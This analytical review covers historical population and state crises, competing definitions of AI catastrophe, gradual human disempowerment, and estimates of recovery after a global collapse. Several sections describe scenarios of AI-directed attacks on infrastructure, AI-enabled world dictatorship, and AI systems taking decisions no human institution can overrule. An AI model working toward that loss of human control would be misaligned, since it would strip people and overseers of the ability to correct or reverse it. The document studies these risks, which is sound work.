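The comparison included only regions that had at least one significant downturn, so its sixteen regions can't show how often populations avoided trouble altogether. Plunkett and Swindles (2022), in *Bucking the trend*, studied the sort of place that such a rule leaves out, a remote upland site in the north of Ireland. People occupied it through the climate swings of the last thousand years, even though it looks like an obvious candidate for abandonment when the climate turned. Leaving such places out makes past populations look more fragile than they were.

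Other omissions make past populations look hardier. A small group that died out after a few generations leaves little to date, so archaeologists are less likely to have enough dates to draw its population curve. Examples include the populations of Henderson and Necker, two Pacific islands that lost all their inhabitants. The sixteen regions are also mostly large, so growth in one valley can hide the emptying of another in the regional total. All sixteen have inhabitants today, so the sample can't be used to estimate how often a region stays empty.

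Nobody knows which of these biases is larger. Missing stable populations distort the estimated rate of downturns, while missing extinct ones distort the estimated rate of recovery, so the missing extinctions matter more for studying unrecoverable collapse.

The curves also show little about who recovered. If one group left a region and another moved in two centuries later, the curve would show a fall and a recovery, although the first group never came back. Migration can also create a downturn where nobody died. Riris and colleagues attribute 20 of their downturns to changes in mobility, and a more mobile population may leave fewer datable remains without shrinking.

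### What happened to states?

Radiocarbon curves cannot show whether a government survived. Evidence on that comes from Seshat, a databank in which historians and social scientists record facts about past societies in a common format. Its Crisis Database covers periods of severe political stress from prehistory to the early twentieth century. Hoyer, Bennett and colleagues criticize research on environmental crises for focusing repeatedly on a few well-known collapses. For example, scholars have blamed drought for the end of the Classic Maya kingdoms, but Japan's Ashikaga shogunate, which was comparable in territory and population, overcame a major drought. Studying only the Maya would lead researchers to overestimate how often droughts destroy states.

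The database shows that a state can survive a severe loss of population. Between the 1580s and the 1630s, parts of the Ottoman Empire lost at least half their people to famine, rebellion and disease, yet the empire put down the rebellions and remained a large, stable state. Hoyer and colleagues credit its irrigation works and food distribution systems, but add that the deaths and displacement relieved some of the pressure on resources.

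According to the record in Seshat's *Crisis Consequences*, the population of the Oaxaca Valley in southern Mexico instead rose to its highest level yet as the state that had long ruled the valley collapsed. By about the year 1000, people had largely abandoned the hilltop city at the state's center, Monte Albán, and 15 to 20 small states, which often fought each other, had replaced the old one. This collapse might not show up at all on a radiocarbon curve for the valley.

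Hoyer, Holder and colleagues (2025) compared 168 crises in *All Crises are Unhappy in Their Own Way*, the main analysis of the database, and found no typical one. The consequences varied widely, were uncorrelated with one another and were largely unpredictable. In an earlier version of the study, which Jehn (2024) discusses in *What factors allow societies to survive a crisis?*, the median crisis lasted 22 years, with a range from under one year to more than 200. About half of the crises involved a civil war, and only about 5 percent ended in some kind of collapse.

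Members of the same team have described their results much more bleakly. Hoyer, Francois and colleagues' *Flattening the curve on societal crisis* reports that the "vast majority" of over 150 crises led to massive loss of life, failed institutions, civil war or complete collapse. Goldstone's *A review essay on End Times* (2023) cites a related finding by Peter Turchin, one of Seshat's leaders, that 75 percent of past societies that showed a certain pattern of rising stress later had some form of state breakdown, including revolution or civil war.

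These figures are compatible because they use different thresholds. A crisis that included a civil war but no collapse counts as a disaster in the 75 percent figure and as a survival in the 95 percent figure. The 75 percent figure also applies only to societies already under heavy stress. It comes from structural-demographic theory, which traces unrest to falling living standards, too many people competing for elite positions, and a state short of money. Goldstone, who devised the theory, calls himself "anything but an objective reviewer" of Turchin's book. *Cliodynamics in indexed scientific literature (2003–2026)*, a review of the field, treats the theory and the Seshat databank as parts of a single research program, so the data are not a fully independent check on the theory.

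Even if the theory is right about when a crisis will come, it doesn't forecast how severe the crisis will be. *Crises Averted* (Hoyer, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2025) compares past crises to a ginkgo leaf, because the pressures beforehand are similar, like the narrow stem, but the outcomes vary widely, like the fan. Sixteenth-century France is at the severe end, with repeated civil wars, a murdered king and more than three million dead.

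The 5 percent figure needs the most care because it looks like a base rate for collapse. In Seshat's records, "collapse" refers to population, and the breakup of a state is coded separately as "fragmentation". If Jehn's figure is based on the "collapse" code, it leaves out cases like Monte Albán and amounts to only about eight crises. Five of the first sixteen records are coded as "collapse", whether definite or inferred: Cahokia, Tiwanaku, the Hohokam, the Classic Maya and the Wari. All five are in the Americas before European contact, where written evidence is scarce or absent.

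The team also dropped about 80 of the roughly 250 crises it identified because they lacked reliable data. If population collapses were more common in poorly documented societies, the 5 percent rate is probably too low. Jehn notes that minor crises are probably missing too, because people had less reason to write about them. Including them would lower the rate.

Thin evidence also affects the severity scores. *Data from: Navigating Polycrisis* (2023) lists thirteen outcomes, such as epidemic, civil war, conquest and the killing of a ruler, which the team adds up to score a crisis's severity. Nine of the thirteen are unknown for the end of the Hohokam culture in Arizona, while none are unknown for the American Civil War. If unknown outcomes add nothing to the total, poorly documented disasters will look milder than they were.

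Some of the codes are also debatable. Seshat marks population decline as absent in the eastern Roman Empire's sixth-century crisis, although, according to the accompanying note, Constantinople shrank from about 500,000 people to 200,000. Perhaps the code refers to the empire as a whole.

### Which recoveries were common, rare or never measured?

Populations commonly recovered from moderate losses, but usually not completely before the downturn ended. A region typically lost between a tenth and a quarter of its people, or of the traces they left, and regained most of the loss within about a century. States also commonly survived crises without losing most of their people, but a state's survival doesn't show that its population recovered.

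The population had returned to its old level by the end of the downturn in only 21 of 154 cases, though that number would presumably rise if researchers followed each population for longer. Societies also rarely came out of a political crisis with better institutions and little bloodshed. Jehn reports that reforms followed 65 percent of crises with a revolution but only 23 percent of those without one, and that worse crises did not lead to more reform. Hoyer and colleagues examine four crises that leaders defused through reform: early republican Rome, nineteenth-century England, Russia under Alexander II, and the United States in the Progressive Era. The Russian reforms, which freed the serfs, held off revolution for only about half a century.

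Much of what a forecaster would want to know about recovery has never been measured across a large sample. The thirteen outcomes in the Crisis Database describe what happened during a crisis, not how long a state took to re-form afterward. Neither Seshat's crisis codes nor the radiocarbon scores track when people regained a lost technology or their former standard of living. Single cases can be dated, such as Greece, which went without writing for about four centuries after its palaces fell, but one case does not give a rate. There is also no rate for recovery after a region has lost nine-tenths of its people, and recovery from the typical fall of 12 to 21 percent is a poor guide to it. History has no cases of humans regaining control from AI, only cases in which people lost control to other people.

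## What should count as an AI catastrophe?

The historical databases record deaths, wars and fallen rulers, but none records human control over machines. In some of the most serious AI scenarios, people lose that control and keep almost everything else. A definition of AI catastrophe has to cover those scenarios as well as those in which cities are destroyed, and distinguish both from disasters that people would recover from in a few years.

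Four invented scenarios make the definitions easier to compare:

- Infrastructure failure: AI agents that run electricity grids and payment networks in several large economies fail together, and engineers need four months to restore service.
- Global breakdown: AI-directed attacks destroy power, food supply and government worldwide, and several billion people die.
- World dictatorship: a small group uses AI for surveillance, policing and war, and takes control of every country.
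- Prosperity without control: companies and governments hand one decision after another to AI systems, until people live comfortably but can no longer change where their civilization is heading.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) describes how an infrastructure failure could grow. Telephone networks need electricity and repair crews need telephones, so a power cut can slow its own repair. Backup systems that look separate can fail together if they depend on the same network. But spare capacity and emergency procedures can stop a failure from spreading.

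### Counting deaths and damage

The essay *Venn diagrams of existential, global, and suffering catastrophes* uses a loose definition of global catastrophe from Nick Bostrom and Milan Ćirković. A disaster that killed 10 million people or did $10 trillion of damage would count, and one that killed 10,000 people or did $10 billion of damage would not. They did not specify whether disasters between these thresholds would count.

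By this measure, the infrastructure failure could count as a catastrophe on cost alone. The world produces about 120 trillion dollars of goods and services a year. If the outage halved production for four months in countries that account for half of that total, the loss would be about 10 trillion dollars. The global breakdown exceeds the threshold many times over. A world dictatorship might never reach it, and prosperity without control almost certainly wouldn't.

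The same essay points out that some existential catastrophes would involve no sudden rise in deaths or economic damage. The clearest example is what Ord calls a desired dystopia, a bad and permanent order that many of its inhabitants favor, perhaps because they share a deeply flawed ideology. A measure based on deaths and economic damage therefore ranks a four-month blackout as worse than a permanent tyranny that took power without a fight. That ranking may suit emergency planners, who have to prepare for blackouts, but it doesn't help decide which outcomes would ruin humanity's future.

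### Extinction, value and potential

Greaves compares four broad ways of defining an existential catastrophe: by extinction, by the value an event actually destroys, by the drop in expected value, and by lost potential.

Extinction is the simplest test, but it needs adjusting. Humanity will die out eventually, if only because the universe will run down, so only premature extinction can be a catastrophe. It also wouldn't be a disaster if our descendants evolved into another species. Greaves therefore settles on the premature extinction of Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life. Humanity survives in all four scenarios, so this definition would exclude them all. She instead uses extinction as a benchmark and looks for definitions that cover any event about as bad. Anyone who doubts that early extinction would be enormously bad will need a different benchmark.

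Under one definition, an event is an existential catastrophe if it actually causes the loss of a large fraction of the value of humanity's future, meaning the value that would be lost if everyone died painlessly today. Whether an event meets this definition depends on what happens later, so nobody could be certain at the time. Suppose a dictatorship uses AI to take over the world and seems sure to last, but falls after ten years. By this definition, the takeover was never an existential catastrophe, although everyone who called it one had good reason to.

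Under this definition, an innocent act can also be an existential catastrophe. Helping a stranger across the road would qualify if it led, through a chain of accidents, to a permanent world tyranny a century later. Greaves finds this a little strange but probably harmless, because it gives nobody a reason to stop helping strangers.

A definition by expected value avoids the wait for the outcome. Expected value is the average value of all the possible futures, weighted by their probability. An event counts as an existential catastrophe if

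E(now) − E(if the event happens) > α × [E(now) − E(if humanity dies out at once)]

where α is whatever fraction counts as "large". Greaves suggests 90 percent but would also accept 50.

To see how much depends on that choice, suppose immediate extinction has a value of 0 and the future, as expected today, has a value of 100. Suppose also that a permanent world dictatorship leaves a future worth 5, and one that people soon overthrow leaves a future worth 100.

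| Chance of overthrow | Expected value after the takeover | Share lost | Existential if α is 50%? | Existential if α is 90%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6 | 94% | Yes | Yes |
| 10% | 14.5 | 85.5% | Yes | No |
| 50% | 52.5 | 47.5% | No | No |

With a 90 percent threshold, the takeover stops counting as existential once the chance of overthrow passes about 5 percent, but with a 50 percent threshold it counts until that chance reaches about 47 percent. So two people who agree on everything about a dictatorship, including its one-in-ten chance of falling, can still disagree about whether it is an existential catastrophe if they use different thresholds.

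Ord's definition by lost potential avoids this arithmetic if potential means the best future that is still possible, but then it gives the wrong answer in a case that Greaves calls "Dictatorship with narrow escape hatch". A totalitarian world government will very probably last until humanity dies out, but people have about a 1 percent chance of overthrowing it. The best possible future is as good as it was before, so humanity's potential is intact and the takeover doesn't count. Greaves concludes that a workable notion of potential has to include probabilities, which in effect makes it expected value. Ord's own account is close to this. In a passage quoted in Convergence Analysis' *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes*, he includes permanent collapses with "some remote chance of recovery" and leaves the threshold vague.

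Anyone who uses expected value must also decide whose probabilities to use. Greaves leans toward the probabilities that the available evidence supports, but people have different evidence and learn more over time. In her case "Secret lock-in", a dictatorship takes over the world and AI makes its rule permanent, but only the inner circle knows this is permanent. Everyone else organizes resistance and reasonably hopes to win. If they learn that they cannot, their estimate of the future's expected value will fall sharply that day, although the catastrophe happened at the takeover.

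Greaves gets the date of a catastrophe right by considering only what an event would cause, not what it would reveal. By the same reasoning, a leaked memo proving that nobody can shut down a country's AI systems would be terrible news, but the catastrophe would have happened earlier, when people lost that ability.

She finds a similar puzzle in takeovers that everybody already knows about. People's probabilities already include the takeover, so it no longer lowers their estimate of anything. She suggests that one answer is to judge the takeover by the evidence from just before it happened.

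### Survival, capacity and control

Sienicki and Sienicki count any of three endpoints as an existential catastrophe: extinction; irreversible collapse, in which civilization lacks the capacity to carry on or rebuild; and permanent disempowerment, in which people lose meaningful influence over where civilization is heading, even if they survive and live well. The endpoints can overlap, and they are not steps on a single scale of damage.

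They define civilizational collapse as a large and persistent decline in the organizational, technological, economic and institutional capacities that sustain global civilization, and they set no numerical threshold. Anyone applying the definition has to choose which functions matter, measure how far they have fallen, and say what would count as restoring them. Leaving out a threshold is defensible, because a single figure for the fall of Rome would have hidden how differently its government, language and pottery fared.

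Permanence is just as hard to establish. Sienicki and Sienicki stress that failure to recover by some date doesn't prove that recovery is impossible. Greece went without writing for roughly four centuries, and an observer three centuries in could easily have concluded that Greeks would never write again. Under Sienicki and Sienicki's approach, the observer should report three hundred years without writing. Calling the loss permanent would require a further argument for why nobody could relearn the skill or borrow it from a neighbor.

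The three endpoints also change how the risks add up. Sienicki and Sienicki use the same kind of product as the earlier calculation for unrecoverable collapse, but for all three endpoints together, and then add a term for permanent losses that no disaster comes before:

P(existential catastrophe) = P(disaster) × P(permanent loss, given disaster) + P(permanent loss without disaster)

If, as before, the chance of disaster is 10 percent and one disaster in ten leads to a permanent loss, the first term is 1 percent. A 3 percent chance that people permanently lose control without any disaster would raise the total to 4 percent, with three-quarters of it coming from futures in which nothing visibly breaks down.

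A world dictatorship run by humans doesn't fit neatly into this scheme, because people survive, civilization keeps all its capacities, and humans are in charge. Sienicki and Sienicki represent human influence as a number between 0 and 1, and acknowledge that the number doesn't specify how people share that influence. If twelve people rule eight billion, it is unclear whether humanity as a whole has lost control. Ord's category of unrecoverable dystopia handles this case better, because it depends on what kind of world humanity is stuck with.

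### Which of the four scenarios are collapses?

Population, institutions, technology and welfare often changed independently of one another in the past, so each scenario needs a separate entry for each of them. The last row adds human control, which ancient societies could not lose to machines.

| | Infrastructure failure | Global breakdown | World dictatorship | Prosperity without control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
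| Population | Some deaths, soon made up | Billions die | Stable, unless the regime kills on a large scale | Stable or growing |
| Institutions | Under strain but intact | Most states fail | One stronger state replaces all the others | Continue, at least in form |
| Technology | Out of service for months | Much equipment and skill disappears | Stays and may advance | Advances quickly |
| Welfare | Drops sharply, then recovers | Catastrophic | Low for most people | High, at least at first |
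| Human control | Lapses, then returns | Depends on whether hostile AI systems are still running | A small group has it | Nobody has it |

Only the global breakdown involves the rapid loss of complexity that Tainter calls a collapse. In the infrastructure failure, ministries, companies and professions still exist when the power returns.

A world dictatorship would increase complexity. Tainter's signs of collapse include flatter hierarchies, weaker central control and smaller political units, and a single government that watches everyone on Earth would show the opposite of all three. A war for world rule could make some conquered states collapse, but the dictatorship that followed would not be a collapse.

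Prosperity without control is a little harder to classify. Tainter's complexity includes specialized work, and if AI systems did nearly all the work, people might have fewer distinct occupations than they do now. Someone who counted only human jobs could call that a loss of complexity. But trade, construction and central coordination would all be growing, and AI systems would still do the specialized work. A society where robots replace farmers does not lose complexity the way it would if it gave up farming machinery and went back to the hoe.

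Some other definitions give the same result. Diamond's requires a drastic fall in population or complexity, which neither of the last two scenarios has to involve. The definition from Steel and colleagues is based on unmet basic needs, so it could cover a dictatorship that starved its subjects but not one that fed them.

Collapse is therefore the wrong model for both scenarios and would mislead a forecaster. The record of populations regaining most of their losses within about a century has no bearing on a population that hasn't shrunk. Under a dictatorship or a comfortable loss of control, the question is whether an order that still works will ever end, not whether people can rebuild what fell apart. Answering it takes evidence about how long regimes last. The warning signs also differ, since either outcome could take shape without famine, civil war or failing states.

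### How continuity can hide a loss

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people might reach prosperity without control even if no AI system ever rebels. In its account, economies, governments and cultures serve people as well as they do because people steer them openly, by voting or choosing what to buy, and because none of these systems can run without human work, which gives people a less visible hold over them. Workers in the United States have received about 60 percent of GDP for over a century, and consumers account for about 70 percent of spending. Governments need taxpayers, clerks and soldiers, so even a dictator has to keep enough people fed and cooperative.

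If AI systems can do the work better and more cheaply, both kinds of influence weaken. Companies that insist on human decisions lose business to companies that don't. Wages shrink, so consumers have less power. Governments come to live off taxes on AI profits. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to states that live off oil, where rulers depend less on their citizens and have less reason to listen to them. A government with automated police and armies also doesn't have to worry that soldiers will refuse to fire on a crowd. AI systems also produce more and more of what people read and watch.

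Each loss then speeds up the others. A company that profits from replacing workers can spend some of the profit lobbying against rules that would protect workers.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than ever, through investments or government payments, but they make a shrinking share of economic and political decisions. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs in a wealthy economy, because AI systems outbid them for land and energy.

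The relative kind is the clearest example of how continuity can hide a loss of influence. GDP rises, crime falls and elections are held on schedule. Politicians still sign the laws, but AI systems draft them and explain to the politicians what they mean. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose artists have better tools and wider audiences than ever while their cultures have little influence in the states around them. A historian who looked only for continuity in language, art and custom would find plenty, and could miss how little influence those cultures have.

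Such a comfortable life could still count as a catastrophe. Ord, whom Convergence Analysis quotes, argues that merely locking in the present state of the world could be one if humanity could otherwise have achieved far more. He compares it to parents who choose not to educate their child. The child may not suffer at the time, but the parents have closed off most of the life the child could have had.

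David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, offered the English monarchy as a different comparison in an interview with Robert Wiblin. English kings once had absolute power and owned everything, but their successors became figureheads with very little room to maneuver. The example shows that a title can outlast the power behind it, but the monarchy lost much of that power in open conflict. Parliament's side beheaded Charles I in 1649, and James II fled the country in 1688 after his opponents invited in a foreign army.

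Detecting a quiet loss would be difficult. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), small decreases in control may go unnoticed until people have ceded their authority. The same paper notes that this kind of loss still has no formal definition, even for military systems alone, and suggests tracking measures of human influence over many years. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, deals with the separate matter of people's influence over their own lives. It examines "situational" disempowerment, in which relying on an AI system leaves a person with a distorted view of reality or with value judgments that aren't really their own. A person could avoid this entirely and still live in a civilization that humans don't control.

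### Would people let it happen?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, doubts that people would give up control so quietly. He accuses Kulveit and colleagues of technological determinism, the belief that technology develops by its own logic and society merely adapts. In their scenario, every feedback makes the danger worse. Jedlička replies that people interpret what is happening to them, organize and fight. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm laborers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. Hollywood's writers have already gone on strike for limits on AI. He can imagine opposing political blocs forming, one of people whose livelihoods depend on AI and the other of people it has displaced.

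Jedlička also expects AI to spread unevenly. The European Union regulates it strictly and has strong welfare states, China's government controls it closely, and the United States has mostly left companies to manage the risks. The "global and permanent" loss of control that Kulveit and colleagues describe would have to happen in all of these places. Fear of advanced AI could even set off what Jedlička calls a social singularity, an upheaval that halts or redirects the technology before it arrives.

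The record of resistance is less reassuring than Jedlička suggests. He describes the direct impact of the machine-breakers as often short-lived. Ordinary people later won schools and votes, but Kulveit and colleagues, following the sociologist Charles Tilly, attribute much of that to governments' need for educated workers, willing taxpayers and motivated soldiers. If they are right, most successful resistance comes from a period when rulers needed the people who were resisting, and AI could remove that need. Jedlička concedes that a government that suppresses a revolt may come out stronger, perhaps for good, and that people could permanently lose control of AI even without conflict.

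His point about uneven spread is stronger. Kulveit and colleagues answer that countries which hold back will fall behind those that don't, and will feel pressure to follow. But the strength of that pressure depends on how much a bloc as large as the European Union would lose by holding back, and nobody knows. If even one major power held out for a century, the others would have lost control, but humanity as a whole would not have. The critique therefore makes a worldwide loss of control less likely, and a turbulent path more likely than a smooth one. It doesn't affect whether a worldwide loss would be a catastrophe.

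Many objections rely on one part of society rescuing another. If people lose their wages, the state can redistribute wealth, and if the state stops responding to citizens, culture can turn against it. *Gradual disempowerment, shell games and flinches* compares this to a shell game, because each answer moves the problem somewhere else. Redistribution helps people who have lost their wages, but it also makes them dependent on the state just as the state becomes less dependent on them. For the rescue to work, at least one system must still depend on people, and the objectors seldom say which one.

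The essay *Preconditions of gradual disempowerment* questions Kulveit and colleagues' assumption that present-day institutions serve people well enough to correct their own mistakes. If that assumption is too generous, everything they build on it needs another look, including their proposals for governing AI. Kulveit and colleagues say explicitly that they are not claiming today's systems are just or satisfy everyone. But if institutions already correct themselves badly, some people have less to lose than their argument implies, and society as a whole has weaker defenses.

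### Whose loss counts?

Ancient laments usually came from people who had lost the most, and writing about AI may have the same bias. Most people who write about AI live in rich democracies and have unusual influence, so a future without influence may look worse to them than to someone who has never had a free vote.

Kulveit and colleagues have a partial answer, because they think that autocrats also depend on human labor. People without a vote can still work slowly, move away or refuse to serve. These are weak forms of power, but they may be the main ones much of humanity has. People whose only leverage is their labor would be among the first to lose influence in a gradual handover, well before the owners of AI companies.

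Some people gain in a world dictatorship, and the end of today's governments would not by itself make it a catastrophe, since people have survived the end of many governments and have sometimes done better afterward. Whether it is a catastrophe depends on whether the new rulers leave their subjects any way to live decently or to remove them. A government's survival is not good in itself either, since every existing state could keep its flag and parliament in a scenario of prosperity without control.

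Worldwide totals can also hide the destruction of a whole people. The Taíno of Hispaniola nearly died out while Spain was building an empire, so a measure of political complexity across the Atlantic world would have shown growth. An AI-run war that nearly wiped out one country's people would be neither human extinction nor a global collapse, and most definitions of existential catastrophe would exclude it. That is a reason to specify who suffers the loss, and not to judge how bad a catastrophe is by whether it is existential.

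Finally, the losers may not be the only ones whose interests matter. On Greaves's impartial view of the future, replacing humans with AI need not be a catastrophe if the AI systems are intelligent and sentient and have good lives. Even AI systems without feelings might create other beings with good lives. Sienicki and Sienicki classify human extinction as existential because they assume it would end humanity's prospects, but they acknowledge that an analyst who counted successors would have to revise this classification. Kulveit and colleagues consider humanity's loss of control a loss in itself. This disagreement is about values, so historical evidence will not settle it.

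### How to state a claim of AI catastrophe

A claim that AI could cause a catastrophe becomes much easier to check if it specifies what people lose, who loses it, on what scale, for how long, and when and on what evidence someone is judging. The four scenarios might then read as follows, with invented numbers:

- Infrastructure failure: households and firms in five large economies lose reliable electricity and electronic payments for four months. Investigators judge this a year after service returns.
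- Global breakdown: half of the world's people die within five years, most national governments stop functioning, and the survivors have less than a 10 percent chance of regaining today's food production and literacy within 500 years. Forecasters judge this ten years after the attacks.
- World dictatorship: everyone outside a ruling group of a few thousand loses every realistic means of removing it, in all countries, with less than a 5 percent chance of getting one back within 1,000 years. Forecasters judge this from everything that outsiders know at the time of the takeover.
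- Prosperity without control: all humans, including heads of government and owners of AI companies, lose the ability to reverse what AI systems decide about armies, laws and investment. This happens in every major power, with less than a 5 percent chance of reversal within 1,000 years. Forecasters judge this at the first date when no institution can overrule the systems.

Stated like this, the infrastructure failure is a global catastrophe if it does enough damage. Each of the other three might be an existential catastrophe, but only because of the forecast it contains. People can dispute that forecast without also arguing about the meaning of "collapse" or "permanent". A time limit such as 1,000 years is shorter than forever, but people can give reasons for and against it. Forecasting surveys need the same details.

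The date of judgment matters most for a dictatorship, because later events can reverse the verdict. Suppose a takeover meets the 5 percent condition, but people overthrow the regime after thirty years. Judged only by the outcome, the takeover was not an existential catastrophe. Greaves reconciles the two judgments by describing the takeover as an existential catastrophe on the evidence available when it happened, and the unlikely escape as an equally large stroke of good fortune, which Ord and Owen Cotton-Barratt call an existential eucatastrophe. Stating a claim's date and evidence allows for this description and avoids penalizing forecasters who were right about the odds.

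The length of the loss needs its own entry because expected value alone doesn't show it. Greaves imagines a sadist who creates an astronomical number of people this century, all in torment, and then dies, after which life returns to normal. With enough victims, expected value would fall as much as it would from extinction, although the future after 2200 would be as good as ever. She thinks it reasonable to exclude such a case by requiring that the loss be permanent.

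The hardest part of defining prosperity without control is dating it, because there is no visible destruction and the people affected may disagree about whether anything has happened. But Sienicki and Sienicki describe meaningful influence as a practical ability to shape important goals, challenge decisions and change the arrangements that govern AI, and people can test whether they have that ability by using it. A parliament could order a ministry to run without its AI systems for a month, or overturn an important decision those systems had made, and see whether the order takes effect.

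## Could humanity recover from a global collapse caused by AI?

No collapse on record has killed more than a fifth of the world's people, according to A Happier World, a video series that summarizes the philosopher William MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*. The Black Death killed about a tenth, and Europe's population needed two centuries to return to its earlier size. AI-directed attacks that destroyed power, food supply and government everywhere could kill a far larger share. To estimate whether humanity would recover, researchers have to work out how many people would survive, what they could still grow and make, and how long societies took to develop the first time. Most of these researchers had pandemics and nuclear wars in mind and assumed that the disaster would end, but one caused by AI might not.

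### Who would survive?

Luisa Rodriguez, a researcher who studies civilizational collapse, estimated the chance that a collapse would lead to human extinction within about a generation. She defines collapse as nearly all of the world's critical systems, such as industrial farming, water, power, transport and government, failing at once for more than six months. Her estimate concerns only survival, so it would count humanity as surviving even if the only people left were a few hundred thousand villagers living on fish and potatoes.

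| Share killed at the start | Survivors | Other damage | Would humanity die out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 billion | None to infrastructure or climate | "Exceedingly unlikely" |
| 90% | 800 million | Wrecked infrastructure and a nuclear winter | "Very unlikely" |
| 99.99% | 800,000 | Wrecked infrastructure, a harsher winter and biological weapons | "Fairly unlikely" |

Rodriguez doubts that losing half of humanity would bring down civilization everywhere. If it did, she expects many more deaths afterward. The supplies in shops and warehouses would keep billions of people alive for only a few months to a year, so survivors would fight over them. Her best guess is that the population would fall from four billion to between 10 and 100 million. The remaining supplies could then last from a year to more than a decade. During this "grace period", a term she takes from the writer Lewis Dartnell,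 people who had never grown food would have time to learn.

The number of people who could survive in the long term after a global collapse depends mostly on farming. Rodriguez cites estimates that the planet can feed about 10 million hunter-gatherers, but perhaps as many as three billion subsistence farmers. Untrained people can starve where others live well, as members of the Burke and Wills expedition did in Australia. But between one and two billion people already farm mainly to feed themselves, and Rodriguez expects more than 50 million of them to keep the skills, land and tools they need.

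Rodriguez supposes that 8 million people survive in 800 separate groups of 10,000, and that each group has a 99 percent chance of dying out. The chance that all 800 die out is then 0.99 to the 800th power, or about 1 in 3,000. This assumes the groups' fates are independent, and she acknowledges that the calculation understates the risk if the same threat, such as a drought, hits every group. She thinks extinction becomes more likely than not only when the number of survivors falls to somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000.

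Rodriguez acknowledges that much of this is rough. She spent only an hour or two researching whether survivors would fight each other to extinction, and she calls the sources for her estimates of leftover supplies particularly poor. Her arithmetic about separate groups is more reliable, because the risk of extinction stays low even if she greatly overestimates each group's chance of survival.

### How long would rebuilding take?

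MacAskill sets a higher bar by defining collapse as losing the ability to make most industrial and later technology, so recovery means industrializing again. As A Happier World summarizes his argument, a catastrophe that killed 99 percent of people would leave about 80 million, roughly the world's population in 2500 BC. But the survivors would have libraries and machines to take apart, and they would probably include some engineers, chemists and farmers. He thinks they would industrialize again, though it could take centuries.

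Jehn starts lower, from a world of hunter-gatherers, and adds up three stages:

- From hunting and gathering to early farming takes about 2,000 years, which is how long the change took in the Near East.
- From early farming to a complex pre-industrial society takes about 2,500 years, the typical period of growth in 23 regional histories from Seshat.
- From there to the level of today's richest countries takes about 500 years, judging by how the share of workers in farming has fallen since about 1500.

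The estimated total for all stages of recovery is 5,000 years, with a range of 3,400 to 8,500. Jehn stresses that the numbers are very uncertain and apply only under good conditions, such as a warm and stable climate. They measure how long each stage takes when it succeeds, so they can't be used to judge how likely success is. Jehn thinks survivors would probably get back to a pre-industrial level within a few thousand years, but is unsure they would get further. Complex farming societies arose independently in several parts of the world, while industrialization began only once, in Britain.

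Jehn's third stage could be much shorter for survivors who can copy earlier industrial technology. China cut the share of its workers in farming from about 80 percent to 25 percent in only 50 years because it could use what industrialized countries already knew. Jehn leaves this out of the estimate, reasoning that no industrial countries would remain after a global collapse. But survivors with engineering textbooks and wrecked factories would have more to learn from than eighteenth-century Britain did, though less than twentieth-century China.

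Rodriguez has tried to estimate how much such leftovers would help, in a draft that she published with a warning that parts of it were probably wrong. She started with the roughly 10,000 years that separate the first farms from the first factories, then multiplied together several guesses about how much faster a second attempt would go:

| What changes the speed | Factor |
|---|---|
| Leftover tools and buildings, set against depleted resources | 0.5 to 1.5 |
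| Surviving knowledge | 1.1 to 2 |
| Faster population growth | 1.1 to 3 |
| Surviving institutions, norms and values | 5 to 10 |
| Possible distrust of technology | 0.9 to 1 |

Together these make rebuilding about 3 to 90 times as fast, so it would take 100 to 3,700 years. If Britain's industrial revolution was a stroke of luck, her estimate rises to 1,000 to 33,000 years.

Rodriguez estimates that recovery would take 100 to 3,700 years. Most of the speed in that estimate comes from her assumption that survivors would keep some institutions and values, which she calls a very speculative guess. If they kept none and her other guesses stayed the same, the range would become roughly 1,100 to 18,000 years. Since writing the draft, she has also grown more worried that technology would stagnate, mainly because extreme global warming could make farming difficult for a very long time.

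Haydn Belfield wrote the chapter on recovery in *How Worlds Collapse*, a collection of essays on past and future collapses. Summarizing it in a comment on the script for A Happier World, he said that a collapse is unlikely to cause extinction or last forever, though neither can be ruled out. He thinks the time rebuilding takes matters less than which political and ethical systems would dominate the recovered world, because those systems might be much worse than today's. A world tyranny would need advanced technology and a great deal of organization, so a humanity that had built one would have recovered by MacAskill's measure.

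| | Starting point | What counts as recovery | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rodriguez, scenarios | 50 to 99.99% of people dead | Avoiding extinction for about a generation | Likely in all three cases |
| Rodriguez, draft | Hunting and gathering | An industrial society | 100 to 3,700 years, or 1,000 to 33,000 |
| MacAskill | 99% of people dead | Industrializing again | Likely, perhaps within centuries |
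| Jehn | Hunting and gathering | The level of today's richest countries | About 5,000 years, if conditions are good |
| Belfield | A global collapse | Rebuilding, under political and ethical systems no worse than today's | Permanent collapse unlikely; the systems are an open question |

Rodriguez, MacAskill and Jehn use different standards for recovery, so the same future can count as a success or a failure. A world with 500 million people, sailing ships and printing presses a thousand years after a collapse would pass Rodriguez's survival test, fail MacAskill's test, and be well ahead of Jehn's schedule.

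### What survivors would have, and what they would lack

Past societies usually recovered with outside help. The atomic bomb killed about 140,000 people in Hiroshima and damaged or destroyed nine in ten buildings, yet the city's population returned to its previous size within a decade. Summaries of MacAskill's work cite this as a sign of resilience, but the rest of Japan could send trains, food and builders. Mycenaean Greece lost its writing along with its palaces, and the Greeks became literate again by adapting the alphabet of the Phoenicians, a trading people from the eastern Mediterranean. After a global collapse, there might be no other society able to provide such help.

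Rodriguez thinks most disasters would spare some places. Even after a nuclear war between the United States and Russia, people could probably still farm in Australia and New Zealand. An AI-directed attack could be an exception, because whoever planned it could choose targets in the places an ordinary disaster would miss.

Countries differ greatly in how much they depend on industrial systems. In the United States, fewer than 2% of workers farm, and they rely on diesel, bought seed and factory-made fertilizer. A family in rural Ethiopia that eats what it grows would lose much less if the electricity grid failed. The people with the best chance of feeding themselves after a collapse are therefore among the poorest today, and many of them have had little access to the technical education that rebuilding would require.

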